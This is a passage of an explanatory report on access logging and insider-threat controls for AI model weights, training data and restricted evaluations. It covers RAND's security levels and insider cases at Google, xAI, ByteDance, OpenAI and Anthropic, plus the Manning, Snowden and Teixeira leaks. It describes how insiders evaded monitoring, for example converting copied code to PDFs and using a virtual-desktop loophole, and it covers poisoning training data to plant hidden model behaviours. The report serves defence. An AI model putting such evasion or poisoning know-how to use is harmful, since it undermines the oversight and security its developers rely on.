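# Access logging and insider threat controls for AI model weights and restricted evaluations

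## What is being protected, and from whom?

An organisation uses access logging and insider threat controls to narrow each person's legitimate access, limit and record how they use it, and review the records. At a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), these people include the researchers who train the models, the engineers who run them and the outside staff who maintain the machines. Many of them need sensitive files to do their work, so the company cannot protect the files by locking everyone out.

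### Weights, training data and restricted evaluations

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement. A developer holds many sets of weights, including checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training, and fine-tuned copies, which are trained further for some purpose. Some of these are more dangerous than the product customers use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points to "helpful-only" variants, which exist inside companies without the safety filters of public models.

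*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a model's weights are worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival who wanted to reproduce either model would also need the data and the training methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

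Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the only trace of a theft may be a record that someone read the file or that a lot of data left the network. The owner cannot get the weights back, because a thief can return one copy and keep another, and nobody can verify that the last copy is gone. When a customer misuses a model through the company's own service, the company can close the account or filter the requests. It can do neither with a stolen copy, and whoever holds that copy can also train the safety measures out of it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had "irreversibly leaked", citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Public disclosure is a more complete loss than private theft, because once anyone can download a model, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies.

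Training data is less exclusive. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief gains less by copying it. The valuable part is often the selection of data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts new methods of cleaning and curating data among the know-how that drives AI progress. A leak can also expose any private or licensed material in the data.

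Alteration is the worse danger for data. A person who can write to a training set can poison it by planting or changing examples so that the model learns a fault or a hidden behaviour. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) updated its guide for employers in September 2026 to warn that privileged insiders could poison training data or change a model's parameters directly. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists maliciously modified data as a risk both when a developer collects data and when it builds the model. Few people would notice the changes by looking through the data, because training sets are so large. GPT-4's reportedly exceeded ten terabytes. Delaney and colleagues add that the damage can compound, because developers use models to produce training data and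 tests for the next generation.

A restricted evaluation is a test whose questions, answers, transcripts or results the developer withholds because disclosing them would be dangerous, spoil the test or move markets. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos Preview model to participants in a virology trial, to measure how much it helped them write laboratory protocols. The transcripts of a trial like that may contain instructions that a public model's safeguards exist to block. If someone copies a question set and a model trains on the answers, the model will score well without having the ability, and the developer can no longer use the test to measure it. Someone who alters a result can make a dangerous model look safe enough to release. Results that leak before a launch can give a trader an advantage. Most of these files are also tiny, so copying them is less conspicuous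 than copying weights in bulk, which run to terabytes. A person can photograph or memorize a test question.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access who causes harm deliberately, carelessly or under another's control. Official definitions start with access and address harm afterwards. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so it includes a former engineer who remembers how the storage works. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), whose team at Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents, also include former staff and unintentional harm. Their collection consists of cases that ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so it is a better guide to the insiders organisations caught than to how many there are.

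Four kinds of insider call for different defences.

- **Malicious.** This person chooses to do harm, for gain or out of grievance. CISA mentions employees who felt passed over for promotion or a bonus, and others who stole intellectual property in the false hope of advancing a career. Some arrive with the intention: RAND describes states that train people to become strong candidates for sensitive jobs.
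- **Careless.** CISA separates negligence, where someone knows the rule and ignores it, from accident, such as a mistyped email address that sends a document to a competitor. An engineer who parks a checkpoint in unprotected storage to save an hour belongs here.
- **Coerced or recruited.** This person acts for somebody else, sometimes without knowing for whom. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target. An employee who finds the company too secretive hears an appeal for transparency, while one who thinks AI is moving too fast hears of a plan to slow it down. Blackmail can start with a request for one harmless file, followed by a threat to report the employee for having supplied it.
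- **Taken over.** An outsider has obtained an employee's password or control of their laptop, and the employee may know nothing about it. Strictly this is an outside attack, but the intruder works with the employee's permissions and appears in the records under the employee's name. RAND accordingly expects controls on insiders to reduce this risk as well.

Any of the four may work for another firm. CISA treats contractors and vendors as a separate category. For AI companies, the most important of these are often the staff of cloud providers, who run the data centres where many developers train and store their models. A technician who replaces a disk there has physical access that the developer did not individually approve and may not be able to log. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access to the machine, who can install something that captures the key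 when a legitimate user next logs in. The risk extends to suppliers' own suppliers. In 2022 hackers got into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of its vendors. Gardner and colleagues recommend explicit agreements with cloud services about access restrictions and monitoring. Without such an agreement, only the provider may have evidence of who handled a disk.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security personnel. They generally agreed that the risk from insiders was significant and deserved substantial effort, though they were divided on the feasibility of many advanced attacks.

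### What an access log contains, and what it is for

An access log is a record of who or what touched an asset, when, from where, with what permission and to what effect. The American standards body NIST specifies a minimum in its Special Publication 800-171, which RAND uses as a benchmark for defence against insiders. The relevant requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, lists the type of event, its time, its place, its source, its outcome and the identity of the people or things involved, and lets organisations add more. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* matches a nearly identical list to concrete data such as time stamps, network addresses, user identifiers and filenames. An invented entry for a set of weights might look like this:

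| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | File read | What happened |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 02:17:09 UTC | When |
| Place | Weight storage server 4 | Which system held the asset |
| Source | Laptop 0831, outside the office | Where the request came from |
| Identity | Account of a named engineer | Whose credentials made the request |
| Object | Checkpoint 112, unreleased model | Which asset |
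| Permission | Approval 5527, "debugging" | On what authority |
| Outcome | Success, 1.1 terabytes read | How much left the server |

No single line here is alarming, but together they describe someone reading an entire checkpoint from outside the office in the middle of the night, which is more than most debugging requires. The entry is equally consistent with a conscientious engineer on a deadline, a thief, a blackmail victim or a stranger with a stolen laptop. It identifies only an account, so investigators need further evidence to establish who used it and why. Tracing access to a person is harder when a program reads the weights. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a manual for systems that hold classified information, calls for enough detail to trace an action to the individual or process that took it, or on whose behalf it was taken. If a training job reads the weights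 under its own machine identity (the account under which a program, service or AI agent acts), investigators learn little unless the log also shows who started the job.

A log can do four jobs. It can help **prevent** a theft, but only by supplying data to a control that acts on it, such as software that totals what each account has read and cuts the connection at a limit. The control has to act quickly, because the 1.1 terabytes in the example take only about fifteen minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second.

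To **detect** misuse, a person or a program has to examine the log entries and notice something wrong. Late detection still helps against a fraud that would otherwise continue for years, but it helps much less with weights, because the loss is complete once they have been copied. Security Today reports that research cited by CISA put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days.

Logs deter misconduct by making people expect it to be discovered, so staff must know about the logging and believe someone reads the results. Logging does little to deter careless staff, who don't consider the risk of discovery, or an intruder using someone else's account, who can expect the account's owner to be blamed.

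Finally, investigators use logs to **reconstruct** an incident. NIST (1997) listed this among the purposes of an audit trail, along with individual accountability, intrusion detection and the analysis of technical problems, and compared a trail that nobody consults until something goes wrong to an insurance policy. After a theft of weights, reconstruction can establish which model was stolen, but it cannot undo the theft. It is far more useful after someone tampers with training data, because a developer that knows what changed, and when, can restore a clean version and retrain the affected models.

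### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale now usually used, which has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker. RAND defined those classes by the people, time and money available to the attacker. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of the attack |
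|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but significant access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support |
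| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND's threat model first includes insiders at SL3. RAND left them out at SL2 while calling them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a company can fully meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to its own staff. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 insider is someone acting with their own resources, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. An employee whom an intelligence service has recruited, trained and equipped has the resources of the higher classes of attacker. RAND reserves its advanced insider threat programme and integrity tests for SL4, so a company that claims SL3 is not claiming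 to withstand a planted spy.

RAND's security levels introduce logging before defences against insiders. SL1 includes an access log, and SL2 adds records of all sensitive interactions with the weights and monitoring of copies across the network. Continuous review by people and anomaly-detection software starts at SL3, along with tighter limits on who may access the weights. At SL4, the company also protects the logs in hardware. An organisation at SL1 or SL2 may well hold evidence of an insider theft without having assigned anyone to look for it.

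The levels reflect expert judgement, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 unattainable at the time.

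In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They renamed the original levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added ISL1 to ISL5 for insights, with both sets covering the same five classes of attacker. A company may choose different levels for the two, such as WSL4 and ISL2, if it thinks its weights are the more likely target. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. To use a stolen insight, the thief must build a model, which takes computing power and talent, but they can then apply the insight to every later model they build.

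Insights are also much harder to log because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the study's expert workshop said that some of the most important could escape through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which no file server would record. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Both scales deal mainly with theft and leakage. They do not cover raw training data and mostly do not cover tampering, so a company could reach a high level on both and still let too many people edit its training sets or evaluation results.

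## What have insiders at AI companies done?

Few insider cases at AI companies are public, and most of those date from 2024 or later. Companies and prosecutors have accused people with legitimate access of copying technical documents, sabotaging training runs, rewriting a chatbot's instructions and bugging a meeting room. Two developers lost control of a model's weights after sharing them with outsiders. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an employee secretly stole the weights of a frontier model.

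### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages about the computing systems Google uses to train and run large AI models. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A rival could use them to design a better data centre, but they contained no AI models.

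Ding could reach much of this material through his job. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for its data centres and, according to the Department of Justice's announcement of his arrest, gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the models they supported. He uploaded files to a personal account on Google's cloud service for about a year, starting on 21 May 2022. The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files, and a new indictment eleven months later alleged more than 1,000.

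In the first indictment, the Department of Justice listed guards, badge readers and cameras at most entrances among Google's reasonable protections. Google also logged certain transfers out of its network. The indictment alleges that Ding copied text from source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Software that looks for known documents leaving a network can easily miss a newly made PDF.

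Google became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. Later that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. Staff searched the history of his network activity only after learning this. They found uploads that began in May 2022, more than nineteen months earlier, which nobody had connected even though the records had existed for most of that time.

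Camera footage also showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was abroad, so the badge log contained false entries. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *When Apple Notes Become a National Security Threat*, a law firm's commentary, differs from the indictment in describing the first alert as a login from a Chinese address that clashed with a badge scan in California. The indictment, which mentions the uploads, is the better authority. Whichever alert came first, comparing login and badge records could have caught the deception.

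Ding resigned on 26 December. The Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, so apparently after he signed the statement that he had deleted them. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

On 20 August 2026, a federal judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld his trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted him of espionage because there was too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI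 trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the remaining convictions and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

### Employees who left for a competitor

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had worked on Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI's complaint alleges that he copied confidential files from his company laptop to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned, and that he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide it. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of records from its security software. If that is right, the review took seventeen days to find what Google took more than nineteen months to find, though Li had already left. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order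 preserved the position while the suit went on and did not decide whether he had stolen trade secrets.

xAI also sued OpenAI itself, and that claim shows the limits of an access log as evidence. A record of copying can implicate the person whose account did it. It says little about whether a new employer asked for the files or used them. In early 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, indicated that she was inclined to dismiss the complaint in full, as Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reported, because it lacked facts to show that OpenAI had directly acquired or used xAI's secrets. At a hearing days later, according to Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026), she questioned whether xAI had plausibly alleged that OpenAI directed the employees to steal. She dismissed the complaint later that month but allowed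 xAI to amend it.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against an unnamed employee who came from Apple, stayed for six months and then went back. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the court filing of 14 October 2026. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some just after midnight on his last day, 2 June. Apple denies receiving the files and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers. The filing responds to Apple's July lawsuit, which accuses former Apple staff of taking hardware secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI disputes Apple's accusation but has agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. Forensic specialists will copy the devices of 14 staff who may hold Apple data. The trial will probably start in October 2027.

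These files concern consumer hardware, so the dispute is relevant here mainly for the timing of the alleged copying. Li and the unnamed OpenAI employee both allegedly copied files in their last days at work, while their accounts still had ordinary permissions.

### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. The intern, Tian Keyu, worked in a research group in its commercial technology division and had permission to use the group's computing cluster. ByteDance alleged that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack colleagues' training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The interference wasted computing time and left researchers with experimental results they could not trust, and it did not require taking anything out of the company.

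The case became public in October 2024, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed the misconduct but called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. ByteDance has not published the records it used to identify him. Social media posts said that colleagues had spent weeks looking for faults in their own code, which is plausible because training runs often fail without sabotage.

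In February 2025, users who asked xAI's public chatbot, Grok, to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and editing it changes the chatbot's behaviour without changing the weights. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

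A second change to Grok's prompt followed at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made the change without authorisation and had circumvented its code review process. It promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI did not name the person responsible for either change.

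xAI evidently had a record precise enough to date the second edit to the quarter-hour. Yet users noticed the problem, in both cases because the output was strange or the prompt was visible. A subtler change, or one to a model that only other researchers used, might have lasted much longer. The company's first account in February also blamed an individual for an edit that its own procedures had let through, and outsiders could not check that account against the logs.

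### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent.

OpenAI had employed Alfozan since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that on or about 30 September staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

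The FBI traced the alleged preparations to the summer. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that about six weeks earlier Alfozan had asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he also asked about building addresses and calendars. An employee arranging a meeting might ask any of these questions, but the hidden microphone makes them look suspicious. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune magazine asked whether the questions had triggered an alert before staff found the microphone.

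The complaint also cites a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom it does not charge. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used that account to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder with live listening and an encrypted memory card.

The room had no camera when someone placed the recorder there. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino, or on about half a dozen occasions, according to ABC News. He was nearby between 2:18 and 6:30 p.m. on 28 September, the same day someone compiled the recorder's software. The footage shows that he had an opportunity to place the recorder, but it does not show him doing so.

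After staff found the device, OpenAI called in the FBI and installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan on 5 October as he entered the room and looked behind the television. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes this footage as showing him plant the device, but staff had already found it by then. On the same day he allegedly left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet, identification and a second recording board inside, and removed the board. When he got the bag back, he reported cash, headphones and other items stolen but did not list a recording board.

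OpenAI said in a statement quoted by ABC News that it had "no indications" so far that Alfozan had improperly opened or removed model weights, customer data or source code. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said none of these things were taken, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The statement is only as reliable as the records behind it, which are not public, and a file server's access log would not record what a microphone picked up.

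Investigators could not recover any files from the recorder's memory card, so they do not know whether the recorder captured a conversation. According to Focal News, prosecutors have since told the court that they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations up to September 2026, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The recordings presumably came from another device or an earlier period. If the allegation is right, OpenAI found one recorder within days but missed the other recordings.

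Lawyers have disputed Alfozan's motive mostly in arguments about bail. At a hearing on 19 October, covered in Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him to an AI venture. They also cited one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for paternity leave. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody.

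On 24 November Tse changed course and granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and put up $500,000, while three friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

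The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the court scheduled a 3 December hearing on the request. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and the record on stolen weights

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small unauthorised group had been using it for about two weeks, since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permissions in that contractor's environment. The group reportedly guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier ones. Anthropic said it was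 investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

The group used the model without having its weights. Its members sent requests to a copy running on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could cut off their access and check whatever records the contractor's environment kept. It could not have cut off access to a stolen copy. Unauthorised use can still do serious harm, since a few hours with a capable model might be enough to find a valuable software flaw.

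Both public leaks of weights that RAND cited began with authorised copies. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, said it was a version of an older Mistral model that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. The Mistral leaker fits CISA's broad definition of an insider, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably does too.

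The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks are consistent with that finding only if theft means taking weights without permission, and not passing on a copy received legitimately. None of the insider cases made public during 2026 contradicts the finding. OpenAI reported no sign that weights had been taken, Ding's files contained no weights, and the Mythos group could use a model but did not have its weights. However, a company might not know that its weights had been stolen, or might have reasons not to disclose it.

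### What the cases share, and which cases are missing

Most of these cases involved access that had already been granted. Ding, Li and Tian allegedly used access that came with their jobs, and the Mythos group relied on a contractor's permissions. Alfozan allegedly entered areas without authorization, but his job got him into the building and gave him an assistant that could answer questions about its rooms.

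Logs were more useful for reconstructing incidents than for detecting them. Google searched Ding's history after learning of his start-up, OpenAI examined its camera footage after staff found a recorder, and people outside xAI noticed the changes to Grok. The clearest exception is xAI's review of Li's laptop, though it took place after he had left. The delays ranged from hours to more than nineteen months and were shortest where the harm was publicly visible.

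The publicly known cases are a badly skewed sample of what insiders do. A case becomes public only if someone detects it and then a prosecutor files charges, the company sues or a journalist finds out. Companies can avoid embarrassment, and avoid helping other thieves, by dismissing an employee quietly, so minor cases and careless mistakes are probably far more common than the public record suggests. Prosecutors also have reason to pursue cases with a foreign connection, and companies have reason to pursue staff who leave for a rival. These two kinds of case may be prominent more because of those choices than because of how insiders generally behave.

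Most of the facts in these cases come from the accusers. A jury accepted the espionage case against Ding, but a judge later rejected it. Officials presented Alfozan's arrest as a counterintelligence success before a court had tested the evidence. Thieves who were never caught do not appear in the record. The judge called Ding's theft feeble, yet Google missed it for more than a year and a half, so there is little reason to assume that nobody more careful has stolen from an AI company without being caught.

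## What do insider cases in other fields show?

Spy agencies, banks and nuclear sites have dealt with insider threats for much longer than AI developers have, and official inquiries have examined several of their failures in detail. The best documented are three leaks of classified American material, by Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira. All three leakers had permission to use the networks they copied the material from.

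### Chelsea Manning

Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks. The documents came from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified as Secret. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told the US Senate that the network had 400,000 to 500,000 users at about 2,000 sites, with search engines that covered every connected agency. Officials had widened access after the September 2001 attacks because agencies had failed to share what they knew. Much of the data had little or no access control.

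The network kept useful records, but investigators consulted them late. Logs from Intelink, the network's search service, covered November 2009 to May 2010. According to *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*, an account of Manning's court-martial, they showed each computer's address, the time, the search terms and the program that made the request. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported an Army investigator's testimony that the logs tied classified files to a computer assigned to Manning. In *PE 135a*, a court exhibit, the custodian of a CIA site on the network describes receiving a request in about May 2010 for audit logs going back to the previous October. Manning was already under suspicion because a former hacker, Adrian Lamo, had given the authorities logs of their online chats. According to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*, those chats started the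 investigation that led to Manning's arrest that month.

The weak point was the copying of data from the network to a disc. Two internal reviews found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the Defense Department could do little to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. The department had begun installing security software on its computers in the United States in 2008. Ferguson told senators that this was harder in Iraq, where many systems were "cobbled together", according to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*.

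Commanders sent Manning to Iraq against the advice of a mental health specialist. Federal News Network's *WikiLeaks suspect deployed despite mental health specialist’s warnings* (2011) reports that an Army investigation thought this decision, and a failure to discipline Manning properly, might have contributed to the leak. Copying files did not stand out there. PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect’s Computer Skills* describes a warrant officer's testimony that other analysts also copied sensitive files to local drives and CDs, and that soldiers kept music, films and games on the secure shared drive.

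By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. The rest could write only under strict controls, such as kiosks that two people had to operate together. Takai and Ferguson said access controls could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but acknowledged that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Many researchers at an AI lab also need large amounts of data.

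### Edward Snowden

Sixteen months after that testimony, Snowden, a contractor who maintained computer systems in Hawaii, began mass downloads from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is part of the Defense Department but runs its own networks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016) put the total at about 1.5 million documents, taken between July 2012 and his flight to Hong Kong in May 2013.

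The NSA logged every action on ordinary desktop computers connected to its network, and Snowden knew this. In August 2012 he asked for a "thin-on-thick" workstation, a desktop computer that displayed a virtual machine running on a server. These were common in Hawaii, so he needed no special approval. The government has censored the technical explanation, but the committee concluded that the arrangement opened a loophole and that the NSA was apparently unaware of it. He had earlier copied files from across the network to his own storage area, which raised no alert because moving large numbers of files between servers was part of his job. He used common downloading tools, such as wget, that administrators had legitimate reasons to run.

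A colleague noticed that Snowden's storage area was far larger than most and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter ended there. Later, after moving to an analyst's job in another building, he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove documents. The committee found no other reason for the visits. Comparing door records with job assignments might have flagged them.

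The CIA, where Snowden had worked earlier, had concerns about him that did not reach the NSA in time. The NSA checked a shared clearance database on 31 March 2009 and approved him on 7 April. The CIA added its entry after that check, and the alert that should have followed failed. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry. A reinvestigation in 2011 still cleared him without contacting his CIA supervisors, and by 2012 he was administering NSA systems in Hawaii.

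The committee thought that detecting the misuse of wget, disabling removable media for staff who did not need it, and requiring two people for transfers would have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it. The Defense Department had adopted roughly the same measures after Manning's leaks. In August 2016, more than three years after the first Snowden disclosures, the NSA had still not finished all its planned improvements.

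The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of the co-workers' interviews. The committee attributed the leak largely to workplace grievances, noting that the mass downloads started two weeks after a reprimand. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics reject that view. The committee's description of the controls is more useful here than its account of Snowden, and depends less on his motives.

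### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts who shared classified intelligence with an online chat group. He needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he began posting as early as February 2022. He posted rewritten text at first, but reportedly worried about being caught transcribing at work, so he took documents home and photographed them.

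His colleagues noticed a good deal:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence and told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he read intelligence. He received an order to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he complied.
- On 25 October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to answer others from classified material. He received an order to stop his "deep dives".
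- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

The squadron told security officials nothing until after the fourth incident, and then gave them a much milder version without the written memos. The inspector general found that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". Many others misunderstood the rules, believing that a clearance and a login entitled them to read whatever they could find. Managers added to the confusion by encouraging technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work.

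The network logged at least some of what Teixeira read. The FBI's affidavit for his arrest in April 2023 used such records to show that he had opened one document about a day before its contents appeared online. But the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs, and a three-person night crew could print large volumes without supervision. The inspector general estimated that proper reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. It could not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had been posting for about five months before the first incident on the list. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a fifteen-year sentence.

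### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

Twitter was a private company with no security clearance system. In 2019 US prosecutors accused two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of looking up users' private data for Saudi officials. Abouammo managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running. Prosecutors alleged that in 2015 Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents, although his job gave him no reason to view such data.

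Twitter evidently had records of the lookups, since prosecutors could count them, but managers didn't confront Alzabarah and send him home until December 2015, about six months after the first lookups. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial. Twitter had treated access to its internal tools as permission to look up anyone, much as Teixeira's unit treated a clearance.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *June 11 Supreme Court Update*, he allegedly received $300,000 for his help and produced a false invoice for the payment when FBI agents came to his home. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying that invoice because prosecutors had charged him in California, although he had made the document in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026).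 The ruling concerned where prosecutors could try him for obstruction and did not reject the evidence that he had passed on users' data.

### When people steal intellectual property

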